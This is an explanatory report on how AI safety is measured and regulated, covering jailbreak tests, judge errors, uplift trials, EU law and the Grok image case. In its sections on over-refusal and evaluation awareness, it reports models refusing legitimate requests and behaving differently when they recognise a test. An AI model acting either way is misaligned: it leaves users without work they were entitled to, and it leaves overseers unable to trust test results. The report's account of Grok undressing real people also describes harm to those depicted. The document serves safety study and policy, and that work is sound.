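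The choice of requests can also favour newer models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says it generated the fixed attacks in its system card specifically to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for those models are expected. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which tests whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks but doesn't make the comparison with Sol fair.

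### Repeated attempts

A low average can still mean near-certain failure against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds follows the same formula as the chance of seeing at least one violating view:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.1%, AILuminate's threshold for "Excellent", the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

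Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of requests on average. The first has a 0.1% chance of failing on any request. The second always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the first model to fail at least once, but a 0.1% chance with the second. Yet anyone who finds a request on which the second model fails can use it successfully every time and share it with others.

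Data on refusals suggest that whether a model refuses often depends more on the wording of the request than on chance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took 4,518 cases in which one of six models had refused a harmless request, and sampled four more responses to each. Only about 9% of the cases produced a mixture of refusals and answers. Harmful requests may behave differently, but a tester who samples one response per request can't tell whether they do.

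People also learn from failed attempts, which raises their chance of success, but a provider may limit their attempts by closing their account. OpenAI partly accounts for learning by testing Astra against automated attackers that adapt during a conversation. When an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. This test reflects the risk from a determined person more closely than an average over single requests does.

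### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test 900 requests, see no harmful answer and then release the model to millions of people. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.33%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extract more information from such a test. Their method has three steps:

1. For each request, estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses.
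2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Work out how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extend that pattern to the number expected after release.

The pattern is that if the highest probability of a harmful answer among a set of requests is 10 to the power −*x*, then *x* shrinks by the same ratio each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer (*x* = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (*x* = 4), the ratio is two-thirds. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

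The chance of at least one harmful answer among *n* different requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This version of the repeated-attempt formula lets each request have its own probability. It still assumes that one answer doesn't influence the next.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but it can't show that a model meets a precise limit.

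For the single worst request, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more worrying than ones that are too high, because they can lead developers to release an unsafe model.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, since checking every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation. They also relied on the assumptions that users' requests after release would resemble the test requests and that nobody would adapt. The simulated deployments were at most a few thousand times larger than the tests, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. The method is therefore better suited to warning of a danger than to ruling one out.

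### Errors by the judge

Every rate cited so far depends on the judge. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compared an AI judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge's labels matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, but they gave an attack success rate of 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from the human labels. The error would matter far more for a safer model, because the judge wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe answers. If a model truly failed 1% of the time, the judge's labels would put its failure rate at about 14.5%.

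In all 43 false alarms, the answer began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless related material, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention. A judge that makes this error would rate a model that refuses curtly above one that explains why.

Judges can also miss violations. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three AI judges did this more often than they flagged acceptable answers. Fanar, one of the three, missed up to 20 violations for every false alarm. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that agreement among judges did not reliably indicate that they were right.

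For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest observed source of uncertainty, and say it can leave a result spanning more than one grade. They designed their judges to miss few violations, accepting many false alarms as a result. They argue that the same bias affects the reference models, which greatly reduces its effect on grades. But shared false alarms also make the measured failure rates of different models more similar. Suppose a model truly fails 0.5% of the time and the reference 2%, a ratio of 0.25, which should earn the grade "Very Good". If the judges catch every violation but also flag 3% of safe answers, the measured rates are about 3.5% and 4.9%, so the ratio rises to 0.7 and the grade drops to "Good".

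Testers can measure both kinds of error by having people label a random sample of answers, including ones the judge passed. They can then apply the correction used for prevalence estimates and should publish both error rates with the result.

### Severity and context

Even if the judge classified every answer correctly, the violation rate would not reflect how severe each violation is. AILuminate counts financial advice without a disclaimer and help with a weapon of mass destruction as one violation each. A model with an overall violation rate of 1% gives about 120 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. If all of them concerned weapons, the rate in that category would be about 12%. Grades for each category would show this, but a vague hint and a complete set of instructions would still count the same.

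Anthropic rates the severity of jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks on four scales: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. An attack success rate measures none of these. A method that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts but gives a beginner an expert's abilities may be more dangerous than one that usually succeeds but yields only what a search engine would.

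Some harm also can't be seen in any single answer. External testers probed Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for about 74 hours, made more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible breaches. According to Anthropic, its policy allowed every request in 10 of them, so a judge who saw one answer at a time would have had no reason to object. Four of those 10 ended in a working attack, though only with the help of a second, less capable model.

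Tests of whole conversations can reveal failures that single-answer tests miss. Without the consumer site's instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of longer conversations. If its replies were independent and each had a 99.90% chance of being harmless, about 98% of 20-reply conversations would contain no failure. The simulated users gradually steered the conversation towards harm, and Anthropic graded the two tests differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone. It does show that a high score on single answers doesn't reliably predict behaviour in longer conversations. With the consumer site's instructions, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 100% of the longer conversations.

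### Refusing legitimate requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so developers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. Anthropic reports an over-refusal rate of 0% for Fable 5.1 alone and 0.34% on the consumer site.

Such figures depend heavily on the requests and on which part of the system the developer tests. In Anthropic's comparison, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of legitimate requests. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators saw Fable 5 refuse about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The system had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic had tested the model without the filters it uses in production, and on legitimate requests that covered a much wider range of subjects.

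*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a separate test of Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts designed to measure over-refusal. A filter blocked 17.4% of the requests, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A tester who examined only the model's own refusals would have missed nearly three-quarters of the total.

The definition of a refusal also changes the result. *RefusalBench* (2026), which sent biology research prompts to a range of models, found an overall refusal rate of 30.2%, or 47.3% if partial answers and empty responses count. Three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its high refusal rate was not evidence that it could tell risky requests from safe ones. A useful report gives both the attack success rate and the over-refusal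 rate for the same configuration.

### Models that recognise a test

The results of a safety test apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions that the request may be a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this happened 10% to 15% of the time in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1% to 3% in earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

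Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how a model's refusal rate varies with whether its reasoning mentions a test. They gave 55 harmful requests to the open model Qwen3-32B and collected 500 answers to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of ability, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety.

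Across all the answers, the refusal rate was 44.7%, which implies an attack success rate of about 55%. Among answers that did not mention a test, the attack success rate was about 65%. If the model behaved that way in ordinary use, the test would understate the attack success rate by ten points. But some requests both look more like tests and attract more refusals, which explains part of the difference. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap between answers that do not mention a test and answers that mention a safety test from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the requests that had most often prompted mentions of testing, so the effect on a typical benchmark would probably be smaller.

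Other results conflict. According to the overview *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of a test had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusal rates in another open model, Kimi K2.5. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may instead comply more readily with harmful requests if the situation appears to have no real consequences. A tester therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to the attack success rate.

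A tester also cannot rely on a model's reasoning text to reveal that it behaves differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7 points remained in one model and 65 in another. A developer could look for a similar gap in safety behaviour by comparing refusal rates in the test with those for closely matched requests from real users.

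## Testing an AI system together with its safeguards

Testing only a model's individual answers leaves out most of the obstacles between a misuser and harm, such as account checks, filters, human reviewers and the work still required after getting an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that these obstacles usually matter more for misuse than the model does.

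### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline reads like ordinary office mail. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees. If one in 1,000 requests for such an email comes from a fraudster, a model that refuses them all turns away 999 honest users to stop one fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the defence in an email scanner, which can check the attachment. They make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would also come up in legitimate research, and about disinformation, which often consists of true statements in a misleading context.

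A company that runs a model for its users has more evidence about each user than the model does, because it can look at the whole account. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a fraudster, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from a fraudster as from anyone else. After one such request, the odds that the user is a fraudster are about 1 to 333. After ten, they are about 59 to 1 if each request is independent evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect it to be much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to refuse it at the time, though they noted in 2024 that developers had published little evidence on how well monitoring worked.

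They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. A developer can still refuse all nudity, which they consider a reasonable tradeoff because it inconveniences users far less than refusing all emails would.

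Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two positions are compatible in practice, because refusal training works best when the purpose of a request is clear from its wording, and outside defences are needed when it isn't. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 support testing both, since the consumer site's standing instructions cut the share of harmful answers elevenfold without any change to the model.

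### Open weights

The model itself matters more when its developer gives up control of the system around it. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, which are the numbers it learned in training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that after release, a model's developer can no longer see how people use it or withdraw the copies they already have. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version.

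If an expert spends 200 hours removing a model's safeguards and 10,000 people download the result, the average effort is just over a minute per person. A test that measures how long one person takes to defeat the safeguards would therefore badly overstate the protection. Well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because retraining a model on harmless data sometimes makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

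This danger is limited because the largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Open release also lets outside researchers check a developer's claims and lets defenders run models on their own machines. Still, Tse and colleagues want open models to trigger concern at a lower capability level than closed ones, because the developer can't tighten an open model's safeguards after release.

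Narayanan and Kapoor would measure the open model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of tools people can already get. In 2024, they and their colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but a substantial risk of intimate images made without consent. Such judgements go out of date as models improve, and by then a developer can't reverse the release.

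Marginal risk also has a weakness as a test of a whole industry. If ten companies each release an equally dangerous model, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk beyond that of the other nine, although the ten together may add a great deal.

### A system assessment in five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse. The Institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI. It asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether all this is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked the procedure through for an imaginary developer. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence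 for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs comes down to five steps:

1. Name the misuser and the harm.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Estimate the effort needed to get harmful help.
4. Estimate how much that help adds to other means.
5. Judge the remaining risk.

Clymer and colleagues assume a novice misuser who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If the safeguards work against this person, a regulator still learns little about whether they would work against a funded team of specialists. The developer would need a separate case for such a team.

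The table lists the safeguards in the example, sorted into the Institute's three kinds. *System safeguards* stop someone with access from getting harmful help, *access safeguards* keep misusers out, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the others working. The last column shows how the list applies to open weights.

| Safeguard | Kind | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | System | Works until someone removes it |
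| Filters on requests and answers | System | Works only where the person running the model adds it |
| Identity checks | Access | Same |
| Account bans and reports to the police | Access | Same |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Maintenance | Finds faults but can't repair existing copies |
| Updates every 24 hours | Maintenance | Works only if users install them |

Testing all the layers together shows how well the system is protected, but not which layer provides the protection. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) separated the layers in biology assistants by recording whether the model's provider had already refused a request before it reached an added filter. On matched pairs of questions, one harmless and one open to misuse, the provider's own safeguards for a Claude Opus model intervened 55.3 percentage points more often on the riskier question. The two added filters that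 seemed to pass the test changed that gap by −4.3 and 0 points, so a buyer who looked only at the final refusals would have wrongly attributed the provider's protection to the filters.

Layers also add up their mistakes. If *P* is the share of legitimate requests that the provider blocks and *D* is the share of the rest that a second filter blocks, the total is

*P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

Mahato found that providers refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions put to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those put to Sonnet 4.6, but none put to Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. Adding a second filter cannot lower the provider's refusal rate, and one that blocks a tenth of the remaining legitimate questions would raise the total refused from 33.1% to 39.8%.

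### Measuring effort

For the third step, Clymer and colleagues replace the attack success rate with time. Paid testers receive a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to the harm and try to get useful answers from the protected system. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Plotting the score against hours spent gives an effort curve for each tester.

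Account bans would interrupt this test constantly, so the developer measures their effect separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the system notifies them, lets them continue and adds time to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If it takes six hours and a tester would have lost four accounts, the system adds 24 hours. The testers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the company.

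The effort curve then goes into a model of *uplift*, the term for how much AI adds to what someone could do anyway:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

added risk = risk with the protected AI − risk without this AI

The chance of success rises with the time a person invests, and safeguards use up some of that time. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Eighty give up after 20 days and 20 persist for 100 days. Safeguards cost them one day of evasion for every day of useful work, so the two groups get only 10 and 50 useful days. With invented success rates, the result is:

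| | Chance of success, 20 days | Chance of success, 100 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without this AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |
| AI without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 2.80 |
| AI with safeguards | 0.3% | 4% | 1.04 |

The AI would add 2.52 successes a year without safeguards and 0.76 with them, so the safeguards remove about 70% of the added risk. Now suppose that evading the safeguards instead takes 15 days the first time and no time afterwards. People who give up after 20 days have five useful days, but persistent people have 85. If those days give them success rates of 0.15% and 8.5%, the expected total is 1.82 successes a year and the added risk doubles to 1.54. A developer who measured only the time to the first harmful answer would think the second set of safeguards was stronger.

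### Judging the remaining risk

The developer releases the system only if the added risk is below a limit it set beforehand, and keeps testing after release. Because safeguards can fail suddenly when somebody publishes a new way around them, the developer in the example promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete failure of the safeguards and found that risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice still needed time to do the work. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and they point out that it would be far too long for a harm that takes only days.

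The paper describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model assumes that AI affects risk only by saving time and that safeguards don't change which requests people make. Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and there is little data on either. If their estimate of the number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, the estimate of risk is too. The estimate of the safeguards' relative effect is more reliable, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out when the developer compares the protected and unprotected systems. A regulator can therefore put more trust in a claim such as "these safeguards remove 70% of the added risk" than in any estimate of the total annual risk.

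The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible route. A developer might instead show that the model is too weak to help with misuse, or that society could withstand it, for instance because AI had already found and repaired the weak points in critical infrastructure.

### How much AI helps a novice

The uplift model requires an estimate of what novices can do with and without AI, and a controlled trial is the direct way to get one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled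 the production of a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part. More people completed the intermediate steps, so those results are a little more informative. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A model that pooled the tasks estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

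*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved longer problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts limited to the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using AI, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

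*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the laboratory trial and complicates the natural conclusion that AI supplies knowledge but not manual skill, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In one task, participants had to choose materials at a computer before doing the laboratory work. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group made the right choice, but only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part to 41%. Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness came after wrong advice from the AI.

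The 41% may overstate how well novices would do, because people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence that current models would fail to help.

Neither trial measured the effect of safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters switched off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but no group used the same models without them. A trial needs three groups to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of its safeguards: one with no AI, one with protected AI and one with unprotected AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies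 and reports that Anthropic ran a three-group trial in 2024, covering both its ordinary Claude 3 model and a version built only to be helpful. The trial found no significant uplift, but with 30 experts split among three groups, it could have detected only a very large one.

Better trials may arrive too late for release decisions. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that long studies don't fit commercial schedules and proposes running one every six months to check whether quicker tests predict the results. It also says nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. Uplift also doesn't translate directly into harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused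 outbreak.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI fall on the model's developer. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). The developer must then test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

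Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act require developers to consider foreseeable misuse before any incident occurs. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, require developers to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For the most capable general-purpose models, the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights and society.

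The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every developer of such a model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and compares the result with limits set in advance, leaving a safety margin. The chapter lists uplift studies among the methods.

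The Code also asks developers to consider a model's "propensities", meaning its own tendencies, such as making things up, breaking the law or resisting changes to its goals. The term doesn't cover how often a whole service produces harm. A model without harmful tendencies can still power a service with a high rate of fraud, because the fraudster supplies the bad intention. Although the law regulates models, the Code also has developers consider "affordances", which include the tools a model can use, how the developer releases it and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

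Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act still wrongly ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, because a less advanced model inside a huge platform can do widespread damage. They consider the Digital Services Act better at identifying systemic risk because it starts from how many people a service reaches.

### ChatGPT's designation

In August 2026 the Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT, along with Reddit and Roblox, for that law's extra duties on the largest services, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

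It was not obvious that the law would cover ChatGPT. In *Between search and platform* (February 2026), Lorente and Gardhouse had argued that ChatGPT combines a search engine with features of a platform, because it answers questions from across the web and lets users publish their own customised versions of it. Its search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, nearly three times the threshold.

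OpenAI already had duties under the AI Act for the model. The designation also requires it to assess the service's risks each year and reduce them (Articles 34 and 35), undergo an independent audit and give researchers access to data. The Code's four named risks are mostly about catastrophes, while the Digital Services Act also covers harms such as wrong answers about an election or a lonely teenager's dependence on the chatbot. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessments added people's unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk.

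Measures made for social media need some adjustment for chatbots. A post can reach a million people, but a ChatGPT answer usually reaches one, so the share of views and the share of answers are nearly the same. It is more informative to measure whole conversations, or a person's use over several months, because dependence doesn't show in any single answer. Sampling private conversations raises harder privacy questions than sampling public posts.

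Newly designated services have four months before the duties apply, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due in December 2026. The first platforms published their 2023 assessments about 15 months after completing them, and with the same delay the public may not see OpenAI's until early 2028. The designation covers ChatGPT, not the model behind it, so another company's chatbot that runs on the same model has no such duties unless it is large enough for the Commission to designate it too.

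### Counting Grok's images

The images people made with X's chatbot Grok at the turn of 2026 show what counting incidents can measure and what requires examining the system's design. Users could ask Grok, in a few words, to alter a photo of a real person, and many asked it to undress women and children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the scale from a sample. Grok's account posted about 4.62 million images on X in the 11 days from 29 December 2025. The Center drew 20,000 of them at random and classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Multiplying each share by the total gives

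4.62 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

4.62 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The first figure has a small sampling error, about 30,000 either way. The second is based on 101 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents an estimate that could be too high or too low as a minimum. Vergnolle also treats the Center's category as a legal one, although a court might not class every sexualised picture of a child as abuse material.

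Definitions affect these estimates more than sampling error does. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and put the share of images that sexualised people of any sex at 65%. The New York Times analysed 4.4 million images from nearly the same days and found that 41% or more sexualised women. The gap of 24 percentage points is more than 30 times the Center's sampling error. The Center also didn't compare the results with the original photos or the requests. Some of the photos may already have been sexualised, and some of the people in them may have agreed.

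Even so, the count showed within weeks, without X's help, that the problem ran to hundreds of thousands of images a day. It can't measure Grok's propensity to fulfil such requests, because the sample contains only requests that Grok fulfilled. If users asked for 4 million sexualised images and got 3 million, the safeguards stopped a quarter of the attempts. If they asked for 30 million, the safeguards stopped 90%. The people in the pictures suffered the same harm in both cases, but the repairs would differ. In the first case, Grok had hardly any safeguards and would need them. The second would show that even fairly effective safeguards aren't enough for a tool that is free, instant and open to everyone.

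### The design questions

Three questions about Grok would have made sense before anybody had counted an image.

| Question | What is known | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool accept? | Photos of real people posted by others, with short text requests | Share of test requests fulfilled, by type |
| What did X test before launch? | The Commission is investigating whether X made the required assessment | Dated test results and the decision to launch |
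| How did the results spread? | Grok posted them as public replies on X | Views, reposts and recommendations per image |

A company could have answered the first question in an afternoon. Testers would upload photos of clothed adult colleagues who had agreed to take part, ask for sexualised versions and record how often the tool produced them. Testing for images of children is harder, because making a sexualised image of a child is a crime in many countries, but testers can check whether a filter stops the request before the model produces anything.

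On the second question, Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessments mentioned Grok, although it was part of the service. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok whether it belongs to X's own service or to a related system. X's 2026 report treats synthetic intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere. Vergnolle also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small makes thorough testing less likely, though it doesn't prove that the safeguards were bad.

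A test of the model alone would miss the third question completely. Grok replied in public, often directly below the original photo, where the woman in it and her followers could see the result. If the same model had run in a private app, users would have had to share the images themselves. Hacker and colleagues call the case a "nearly perfect example" of a risk that arises from joining a model to a platform.

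On 9 January, X let only paying users send image requests to Grok's account on the platform, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it and made them easier to identify. On 14 January, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, which reduced the chance that an attempt at misuse would succeed. Drawing the same kind of sample before and after each change would show how much each one helped.

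This example also shows a limit of the safety case described by Clymer and colleagues. Their novice needs weeks and many answers, which gives the developer time to react, but a sexualised image takes one request and a few seconds. At the Center's estimated average rate, taking a month to react would have allowed about 8 million more images. For harms this quick, the developer needs the evidence before launch.

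### The inquiries and the nudification ban

The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, including whether X sent the Commission a separate assessment before launch. The case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. Ofcom had opened its own investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and gave an update on it in October. Opening an investigation does not mean that a regulator has found that X broke the law.

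Ofcom could investigate X because users share content there, but it said in January that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. It makes little difference to a woman whether someone altered her photo on X or in the app.

The EU has since added a rule about the tools themselves. An amendment to the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans certain practices involving AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. It covers images, video and sound, and it prohibits three things:

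- putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content
- putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- using a system to make it

The first rule covers apps that advertise undressing people, and a regulator can prove a breach from the advertisement. The second rule is the important one for general tools such as Grok, because it makes the lack of safeguards a breach in itself. Unlike the extra duties of the Digital Services Act, it applies regardless of how many users a service has. But "reasonable" doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail, and tools can't detect consent any better now than in 2024. The safest course for a provider is to refuse every edit that undresses a real person, even though a few of those people will have agreed to it.

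Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had finished enforcing the existing ones. The ban does cover small providers that fall outside the duties on very large platforms, but it is narrower than the public debate suggests. An edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini counts towards the Center's 3 million but may fall outside the ban if it shows no intimate parts. The AI Act's duties on people who use AI systems also exclude personal, non-professional use, so someone who downloads an open model and alters a neighbour's photo at home is dealt with under their own country's criminal law.

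## Which measures a regulator can audit

A provider accused of breaking the EU's ban on nudification tools will probably defend its safety measures with a number, such as the share of test requests its filter blocked. The regulator then has to decide how far to trust that number. Regulators face the same decision with a marketplace's removal total or a video app's estimate of how many teenagers see self-harm clips.

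### Six tests for a measure

A measure that a regulator can audit should pass six tests:

1. Its definition is fixed. A prevalence figure fails if the company can halve it by rewriting a rule.
2. The regulator can get the raw data, such as the sampled posts or the test logs, as well as the total.
3. Another team can reproduce the result from the same data or by repeating the test.
4. The result is linked to a design choice, so that it shows what the provider could change.
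5. The figures are comparable over time or between services.
6. The provider can't easily improve the figure without reducing the harm.

It is hard to pass all six at once. If a regulator publishes 1,000 harmful requests for testing chatbots, anyone can reproduce the results, but a developer can also train its model to refuse exactly those requests. The regulator can measure how much this training inflates the score by keeping a second set private, as MLCommons does. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of the public requests and 80% of similar private ones. With 1,000 requests in each set, a 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance, so the developer has probably fitted its safeguards to the public test.

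### How the EU's independent audits work

The main outside check on very large platforms is the yearly independent audit under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. The platform pays for the audit and chooses the auditor, after checking that the firm is independent and has the right expertise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) lays down the procedure:

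1. The platform hands over a description of its internal controls, its present and past measurements, and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. The auditor works out where it is most likely to reach a wrong conclusion and plans its checks accordingly.
3. The auditor tests the internal controls and analyses evidence of compliance. It must also test the service itself, including its algorithms, if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.
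4. For each duty, the auditor concludes that compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it can't reach a conclusion, it has to explain why.
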